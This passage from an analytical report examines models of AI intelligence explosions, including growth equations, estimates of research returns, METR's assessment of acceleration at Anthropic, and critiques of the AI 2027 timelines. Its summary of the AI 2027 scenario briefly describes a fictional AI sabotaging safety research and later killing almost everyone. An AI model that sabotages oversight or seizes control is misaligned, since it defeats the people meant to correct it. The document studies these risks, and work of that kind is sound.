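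Even with ε fixed, modellers who agree about AI can get different dates from the phrase "a doubling time of 4.5 months". Li and colleagues calculate three of these dates. If the phrase describes the growth rate at the starting moment, the explosion comes at 16.65 months. Because growth is accelerating, the first doubling then takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, the explosion comes at 19 months. A modeller who forgets the logarithm and sets the growth rate to one divided by 4.5 gets 11.54 months.

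### Discoveries that arrive at random

In Li and colleagues' version with randomly timed discoveries, each discovery multiplies A by a fixed amount, and discoveries arrive more often as A rises. An explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible if r is 1 or less. The random timing affects only the date of the explosion, and how widely that date varies depends on the size of a typical discovery.

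| Improvement from each discovery | Average date (months) | Middle 90 percent of dates (months) | Chance within a year | Discoveries needed to detect acceleration | Average time left at detection (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost none | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7 percent | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14 percent | 9 | 1.7 |
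| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20 percent | 5 | 0.3 |

Every row has the same ε and the same average starting rate of progress, and only the size of a discovery varies. Yet the chance of an explosion within a year ranges from almost zero to one in five. Li and colleagues say that the size of a discovery has no direct empirical counterpart. A modeller has to choose it, and what counts as one discovery is partly a matter of definition.

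As the explosion approaches in this model, the range of likely dates narrows in calendar time but stays just as wide in proportion to the time remaining, because the process after any discovery is a sped-up copy of the whole. If each discovery doubles A, the average time remaining is always 4.22 times the current expected doubling time, and the middle 90 percent of outcomes runs from about 2.1 to 7.1 times it. When the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, that range is about 10 to 32 months. When it is one month, the range is about two to seven months. If each discovery instead raises A by 1 percent, the proportional spread is only about 4 percent, but it also stays constant as the explosion approaches.

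Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing before the explosion. With doubling-sized discoveries, it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95 percent chance. Li and colleagues conclude that a plan based on this model should be tied to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

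All of that assumes that ε is known. If it is uncertain, the average wait can be infinite even when every possible value of ε guarantees an explosion, because the waiting time is proportional to 1/ε and grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Suppose ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. Values between 0.001 and 0.01 are ten times less likely than values between 0.01 and 0.1, but the waits are ten times as long, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. Each further tenfold step towards zero adds that amount again, so the total has no limit.

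Li and colleagues illustrate this with one published range for r, which has 90 percent of its probability between 0.73 and 2.09. That range implies a 74 percent chance of an explosion. If one happens, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. Counting the cases with no explosion as infinite waits raises the median to about 27 months. A forecaster could therefore correctly calculate 17 months, 27 months or infinity from the same inputs. Medians and percentiles at least stay finite, so a forecast that gives only an average date deserves suspicion.

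The last two columns of the table come from a test that favours the observer as much as possible. The observer sees every discovery, knows the initial rate of discovery, and knows exactly how quickly that rate would rise if progress were accelerating. After a set number of discoveries, the observer must decide whether the rate is steady or rising, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case. When acceleration is gradual, the test requires roughly 3.19/ℓ^(2/3) discoveries, where ℓ is ε times the natural logarithm of the improvement factor. Halving ε therefore requires about 59 percent more discoveries.

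If progress consists of many small discoveries, the observer can recognise acceleration with most of the time still left. But if each discovery doubles A, the observer decides after 17 months on average, with less than two months left and progress already more than ten times as fast. Real observers would be at a disadvantage because they see papers and product releases instead of discoveries, and they don't know the starting rate. If they know only that ε is above zero, no fixed number of observations is enough, since the acceleration could always be too slight to detect. They might partly make up for this by inspecting how a laboratory does its research, which the test leaves out.

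### A different growth law

The calculations so far all assume that progress depends on A raised to a power, an assumption Ord (2026) questions in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Economists use a power because it is convenient, since changing one number lets them describe fading, exponential or explosive growth. With this form, superexponential growth always ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that it need not with other forms.

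The equation can be written as dA/dt = f(A), where f is any positive function. A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time A needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. If f(A) is A^(1+ε) and ε is positive, the integral is finite and there is a singularity. If f(A) is A log A, the integral grows as log(log A), which increases extremely slowly but without limit. Growth is still superexponential, with A becoming an exponential of an exponential of time, but A is finite on every date.

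A comparison shows how easily a modeller could confuse the two. Take the 4.5-month starting doubling time and an ε of 0.39, so that each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31. A second modeller instead adds 27 percent of the *starting* growth rate at each doubling, which corresponds to

dA/dt = gA(1 + 0.39 log A)

with A starting at 1. This equation behaves like A log A once A is large. After six months the first equation puts A at 3.1 and the second puts it at 3.0. After a year the figures are 26 and 15. Shortly before 17 months the first equation reaches infinity, while the second has reached 82. The finite forecast moves as well. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 15 months in the first case and after 38 in the second. Six months of data could hardly tell these equations apart, and no amount of care in estimating ε would help, because both use the same value.

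The second form could arise in practice. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and they learn a little from each other's work, so that each one's productivity grows with the logarithm of A. Their total output is then proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for the same reason, and also thought that infinite knowledge was hard to explain in a finite world. Ord concedes that such functions fall in a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity, and that diminishing returns could easily push growth out of that range. His stronger argument against the singularity is about time.

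### The time each round takes

An AI system can improve its successor only in rounds. In each round, someone, or some system, has to design a change, train on it, test it and put the result to work before the next round can start. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and a nearby loudspeaker also happens in rounds, because each increase in volume has to travel back through the air before the microphone can pick it up. Those rounds are so short that a smooth equation describes them well. But training runs for leading AI models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, which is long compared with a 17-month explosion.

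Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit over the rounds. Rounds lasting a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, meet the first condition because they add up to one year. Rounds lasting one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink, but their total grows without limit. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains become.

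Whether there is a singularity depends surprisingly little on the size of each gain. If the *n*th round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. If the *n*th round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, because the rounds shorten just fast enough for infinitely many to fit in a finite time. Forecasters usually track doubling time, but a falling doubling time doesn't show whether there will be a singularity. It can fall towards zero because the gains are getting larger, even while each round takes as long as before.

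Reaching a singularity would require doublings that take less and less time. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. Working at twice the speed, they finish the next in one year, then the following two in six months and three months, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* used a similar series, in which each doubling of the time horizon could take less time than the last. With Chan and colleagues' values, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes 16 days. Chan and colleagues mention ways to avoid a full training run, such as repeatedly improving an existing model, but say that nobody knows how far these can go.

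Li and colleagues reach the same result from the original equation. If AI research effort depends on the software that existed a fixed time earlier, the singularity disappears for any value of r, however short the delay. Growth still accelerates, though. With a three-month delay and the same r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had doubled in efficiency ten times by some late date, it would have doubled about 20 times roughly six months later. The proof applies only when the whole feedback loop is delayed, so the singularity could return if some improvements also fed back instantly. Ord expects at least part of any important loop to take some minimum time.

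He thinks progress will most likely go through several phases. It starts at the exponential rate that human research sustains. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as the software approaches some limit. That limit might come from physics, the type of algorithm or a shortage of suitable training data, and it may be far below the greatest possible intelligence.

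### The quantity that grows

In the core equation, A measures efficiency, so the explosion consists of ever more copies of equally capable researchers. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, but the literature does not yet model that directly.

Intelligence has no agreed scale. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line for decades, but a rating is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds themselves. A forecaster can therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth, or superexponential growth into exponential growth, by choosing another reasonable scale. Taking the logarithm does not remove a singularity, though, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite.

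Some infinities in growth curves disappear when the scale is changed. Suppose A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. If its error rate falls to zero on a certain date, A becomes infinite on that date, but this only means that the AI now succeeds every time. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind METR tests, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. A curve in which the time horizon becomes infinite in a given year might therefore be correct but provide little information about superintelligence.

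### What survives a change of equation

The idea of a threshold holds up best. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives it without assuming any fixed power. The growth rate is rising if making software 1 percent better makes it improve more than 1 percent faster, with human labour and computation unchanged. This figure adds up all the routes by which better software feeds back into research. In the core equation it is always 1 + ε percent, which gives the old condition that ε must be positive. In the paper's version it can change as growth proceeds, so progress might accelerate and then slow when some input runs short.

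Versions of the threshold appear in quite different models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models laboratories as a network in which improvements spread after a delay. The network can cross the threshold even when no laboratory would cross it alone.

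The numerical value of the threshold is less certain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) keeps the idea equation but makes research effort depend on both labour and the computation that researchers need for experiments. If a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises effort by only s percent while computation stays fixed, the condition becomes λs > β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, growth explodes only if s is above about 0.72. If experiments and labour have to grow in fixed proportion, s falls to zero and progress slows regardless of r. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, so the outcome depends on which inputs stay scarce and for how long.

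Almost any change to a growth model changes the dates it predicts. In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years with full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere. This differs from the 17-month figure partly because the two models include different things, and averaging them would not produce a better date. Adding a fixed delay or using an A log A law removes the singularity itself. The power-law equation cannot predict how far AI gets before progress levels off, because it contains no limit.

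Critics can fairly conclude that nobody should treat an explosion date from this equation as a forecast. Ord strengthens their case by pointing out that whether growth reaches a singularity depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, while observers have data only from the levels already reached. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would be no singularity. Measurements showing that ε is positive today are therefore only limited evidence for an explosion.

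In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues note that this does not follow if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Good gave no date, so he avoided the obvious kind of false accuracy, but he left unstated an assumption about returns that the growth equation makes explicit. Ord's work also gives regulators a specific figure to request, the time each kind of training round takes inside the leading laboratories.

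Ord defends limited use of the hyperbola. An exponential can describe the early spread of a population very well, although no population grows forever, and a hyperbola might likewise describe AI progress through an enormous range of capability before some limit slows it. This is reasonable, but a forecaster needs to know in advance where that range ends. With the values above, software efficiency doubles twice in the first eight months, and the next doubling takes about 2.6 months, less than a long training run. From then on, the equation works only if most improvements reach the research process without waiting for such a run. A forecast for the first eight months is therefore much better supported than one for month 17, although the curve gives both with equal precision.

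Growth could be worrying even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the acceleration stopped there, a decade of progress would arrive every year. In the core equation, diverting effort to safety can postpone the explosion. If half the AI workforce were permanently diverted, the explosion would come after about 44 months instead of 17. To prevent it altogether, the diverted share would have to keep rising, reaching 47 percent when software was ten times as good as at the start and 85 percent when it was a thousand times as good. Li and colleagues also construct a case in which the diverted share approaches 100 percent and growth stays exponential, but the ability to oversee AI still falls further behind what the AI can do.

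## Measuring the decisive quantities

To estimate ε, forecasters need records of past growth. The longest record anyone has used to look for explosive growth is that of world economic output. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a growth equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The fitted equation implied explosive growth, with output becoming infinite at a median date of 2047. But actual growth was faster than the equation predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in recent decades.

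Ben Garfinkel objected the same year, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that most of the early figures are little better than guesses. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so scholars infer it from rough population estimates and assumed living standards. A long period of slow growth followed by one jump around 1800 fits such poor data about as well as a smoothly accelerating curve does, but it does not imply a singularity. Roodman's margins of error cannot settle which is right because, like von Foerster's, they assume the curve is right. Software research has a much shorter record, but people measured it as it happened.

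### Returns to software research

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the core growth equation can hold only if

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

For example, if efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), dividing the speed of progress in several areas of software by the growth of research inputs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI research, measuring the number of researchers in each field by counting everyone who had published papers in it. Chan and colleagues got their values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

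*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) had already covered five kinds of software, including the chess engine Stockfish and programs that solve logic problems. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) added an estimate from computer vision. Most of the ranges below are 90 percent intervals, but the one for chess is a 95 percent interval.

| Field | Study | Range for r |
|---|---|---|
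| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Logic solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.07 to 3.21 |
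| Several | Eth and Davidson | 1 to 4 |

Most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they leave open whether growth would explode. The central estimates also give very different dates. With β at 1.01 and the same starting growth rate as before, Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models puts the explosion about 7 months after full automation, and their figure of 1.26 for computer vision puts it about 25 months after. The central estimate for chess is 0.83, at which growth would not explode.

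Even an exact value of r would not determine the date of the explosion. The date depends on the difference between λ and β, but researchers can estimate only their ratio from steady growth. If r is 1.39 and λ is 1, the highest value that Jones's model allows, then β is 0.72, ε is 0.28, and the explosion comes after 23 months instead of 17. To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need periods when growth sped up or slowed down, and the record has few of them.

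Dividing one growth rate by the other can also mislead. Erdil and colleagues found that in chess, the field with the best data, this shortcut probably gives a value that is much too high. In their own analysis, they found a statistically significant link between research effort and progress in chess, but called it weak evidence because they could not correct for reverse causation, such as progress attracting more effort.

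The researcher count is another weak point. Chan and colleagues note that a narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to it, while a broad one includes people who did not. Either error distorts the estimate of r unless the number of people counted grew at the same rate as the number who contributed.

A more serious difficulty is that computation grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the best software ideas of the past decade help mainly at large scale. The gains from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are small when there is little training computation and grow as it increases. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit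 depends on scale. If future improvements are similar, the historical values of r overstate what r would be in a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed.

Other omissions shift the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which would understate its value if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one.

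### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) begins by questioning that last assumption. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, points out that under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces the equation with a model in which research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do.

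AI progress then has two margins. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computation does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans hold everything else back. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. An explosion therefore requires two ratios to be above 1:

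efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R)

The symbols stand for the six inputs in the table below. Growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, so 0.92 means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. The last column gives the share of uncertainty about an explosion that would disappear, within the model, if each input were measured exactly on its own.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of uncertainty |
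|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| g_R, growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| σ, how well some tasks can substitute for others | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| s, software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| g_h, growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

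Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He uses METR's test suite to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that humans still do. About half of the growth in horizons came from extra training computation, so he counts only the part due to software.

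The baseline values give capability returns of 3.45 and efficiency returns of 1.07. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. In 49 percent of them, both ratios were above 1, which produced an explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition held in 7 percent, and neither held in 7 percent.

Some of the weakest data have little effect on the conclusion. The estimate of k rests on 15 tasks longer than four hours, and including tasks down to one hour lowers it from 1.31 to 0.52. Even at 0.52, capability returns would be about 1.4 with the other inputs at their baselines, so the condition would still hold. Efficiency returns, however, are so close to the threshold that any sizeable error changes the answer. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with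 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

Efficiency growth is also hard to measure. The model requires an estimate of how quickly the computation needed to run an AI at a fixed level of performance falls. Tadepalli's main source estimates this at 1.17 per year, based on the prices of models with publicly available weights on a test of graduate-level science. He combines it with three estimates based on training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that does not depend on scale. He gives the price-based estimate half the weight and each of the others a sixth.

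### What 49 percent means

With 200,000 runs, the sampling error in the 49 percent figure is only about a tenth of a percentage point. But Tadepalli says the figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He adds that such noisy data cannot support a precise probability.

In his simulations the efficiency condition holds 56 percent of the time. That figure depends heavily on how he weighted his four sources, and no experiment determines the right weights. With the same method, equal weights would give about 42 percent, and dropping the lowest source would give about 70 percent.

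The range for efficiency growth also understates the disagreement among its sources. Tadepalli averages the four rates and then averages their margins of error, which gives a range of 0.42 to 2.02. One of his sources, at 0.09, is far outside it. If he had instead drawn each run's rate from one source at a time, the rates would vary much more, and roughly one run in six would miss the threshold by a wide margin. The efficiency condition would still hold in about 57 percent of runs, almost the same as before.

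The baseline for research staff growth reflects hiring at leading laboratories, where staff numbers have more than doubled each year. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year, but his range does not extend that low. Using that figure would raise the estimated efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. The lower growth rate could be right if laboratories draw heavily on outside research, and the higher one if they rely mostly on their own.

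So quoting 49 percent as the chance of an intelligence explosion is false accuracy. The figure can still be used to express how little we know, if readers understand it to mean that the central estimate is close to the threshold and the errors are large. Any model with those two features will give a figure near 50 percent, almost regardless of its other details.

The more useful result is the 45 percent in the table, which is the share of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome that would disappear if someone learned the rate of efficiency growth. In the model, this would on average reduce the uncertainty from roughly that of a coin toss to that of a five-to-one bet. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. Researchers can act on this by measuring efficiency at the leading laboratories. They could not have learned what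 to measure from a single probability.

But this ranking also depends on the chosen ranges, and it covers only what the model includes. Tadepalli leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments, so it has no share of the uncertainty, even though he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient.

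False accuracy is harder to avoid in Tadepalli's policy calculations. He calculates that, in the model, regulators could rule out an explosion by lowering efficiency returns about 6 percent from the baseline. But his 95 percent interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the low end regulators would not need to lower returns at all, and at the high end they would have to lower them by 60 percent.

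### Measurements inside a laboratory

All of these estimates rely on public data, mostly from years when AI did little of the research. METR staff had access to more recent evidence during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved held this view.

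The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on METR's assessment, gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers the scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, below the bottom of the interval. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall uncertainty was therefore wider than the interval, and its staff would not have been surprised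 by a true figure close to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models would therefore find less acceleration and could not check the difference.

None of these ranges accounts for the possibility that the index measures research progress poorly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the original index, gave a similar warning about an earlier acceleration, which seemed to begin with the first reasoning models in 2024. That acceleration also shows that a new training method can speed up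 progress without AI having taken over the research.

METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has risen by 90 percent, AI accounts for 72 percentage points of that increase. With the estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, AI accounts for 32 points, and the full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times gives 8 to 152 points. The 80 percent guess is also very uncertain, which would widen this range further.

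Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning and must partly take its judgement on trust, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

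People can easily build more precise claims on top of the estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster AI must have made Anthropic's researchers. Software is only one source of progress, so she reasons that software improvement must have sped up by a factor of two to three. She then assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so she squares the factor to get four to nine. She raises this to roughly ten because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner.

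Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The squaring step assumes that labour accounts for half of research input, and the result is sensitive to that share. The range of four to nine would become about three to five if the share were two-thirds, and 8 to 27 if it were one-third. Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, but their reports are weak support for her result. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

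Small differences in these figures can still have consequences. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the uncertainty is as large as METR's.

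Even a perfect measurement of the acceleration would not show whether ε is above zero. AI could double the pace of research by taking over most of the coding, but progress could then slow again if each further improvement required more research effort than it added. Figures on AI use do not answer the question either. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday, but note that this measures activity rather than returns to research.

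Chan and colleagues say that to estimate the returns, researchers need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They would also need Tadepalli's missing rate, which is how fast the cost of running a leading model at fixed performance falls. Companies already hold much of this information, but sharing it could help their competitors.

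## Outside reviews of the AI 2027 model

The growth equation describes what happens after AI takes over AI research, but a dated forecast also requires an estimate of when that will happen. The most widely read such forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. They released the code behind its timelines, so outsiders could check how the model produced its dates.

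### The scenario and its two methods

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, its AI systems help it make software progress 1.5 times as fast as human researchers would alone. In early 2027, AI is close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI then goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down for a few months, which is just enough to prevent that outcome.

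The AI 2027 group chose its story's timeline before it built its timelines model. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing in early 2024, a year before METR published its time horizons. The group built the model late in the project, when moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the model mainly as an explanation of the group's reasoning.

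Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, use two methods to estimate when a company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

The first, time-horizon extension, starts from 15 minutes, the best public model's time horizon at 80 percent success in March 2025, and initially doubles it every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work. Lifland estimated ten years, with an 80 percent range from one month to 1,200 years. Each forecaster gave a 40 to 50 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a similar chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last, and a 10 percent chance that doublings would slow down.

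The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time until AI can handle projects that take a person a few weeks. Six further gaps follow, such as working in very large codebases or without ready-made tests, and the forecasters estimate how many months of progress each one needs. The median estimates for these six gaps add up to 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, at the 2024 pace of progress. Both methods then shorten the wait to allow for AI's growing help with research.

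The table gives the median year for a superhuman coder, with 80 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no estimate |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

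These ranges are hardly overprecise, but the scenario's name was, because it gave only a single most likely year. *Comments on AI 2027*, an early critique, objected that, by the forecasters' own medians, the warning "will be falsified immediately before it is needed". Lifland told AXRP that the name had helped focus people's attention on the year more than the group had expected.

### A curve that ignores its starting point

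In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published the most detailed review of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal examined the write-up and about 300 lines of code, concentrating on the curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the reduction each time. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − α), then T₀(1 − α)², and so on. As in Solomonoff's example, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

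T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀/α

With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is January 2029 if one counts from April 2025. In terms of time t, the curve is

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − αt/T₀)^b, where b = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α)

and H₀ is the starting horizon. For α = 0.1, b is about 6.6. This is the same hyperbola as in the core growth equation, with an ε of 0.15.

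Each curve reaches infinity at time T₀/α, which doesn't depend on H₀, so the date is the same whatever AI can do at the start. The next table shows how many months each curve takes to reach the two forecasters' thresholds, before the model's other adjustments. A month and a half of work is about 250 hours.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
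|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs used other curves.

Lifland has since replied in his and Jurkovic's write-up that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance that growth is already accelerating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the test exposed a fault but noted that the model was meant to run only from the present.

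That defence is fair for horizons of nanoseconds, but the problem also appears at 15 minutes. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, yet on the accelerating curve this adds less than eight months. What an AI must be able to do to replace programmers therefore hardly affects those runs, though it seems like the central question. The results depend much more on α. At 15 percent, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months, in October 2027, and at 5 percent, after 90 months, in October 2032.

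The original model set α at exactly 10 percent in every accelerating run. Lifland told AXRP that this was a crude choice that had seemed roughly reasonable. The scenario's website supported it with a guess that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and six successive reductions of 10 percent leave about half. But nobody has a way to measure how much easier the later step is. Assuming it is only a third easier gives an α of 6.5 percent and an infinite horizon after 69 months, while assuming it is three times as easy gives 17 percent and 27 months.

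AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045. An α of 1.9 percent would give that date. Lifland replied that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters agreed on which trend to extend and what its levels meant.

When Lifland let α vary in a May 2025 update, the median moved by only about a month. Fixing α distorts the spread of the forecast more than the median, because it makes the dates of the accelerating runs bunch together.

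### Checks against the past

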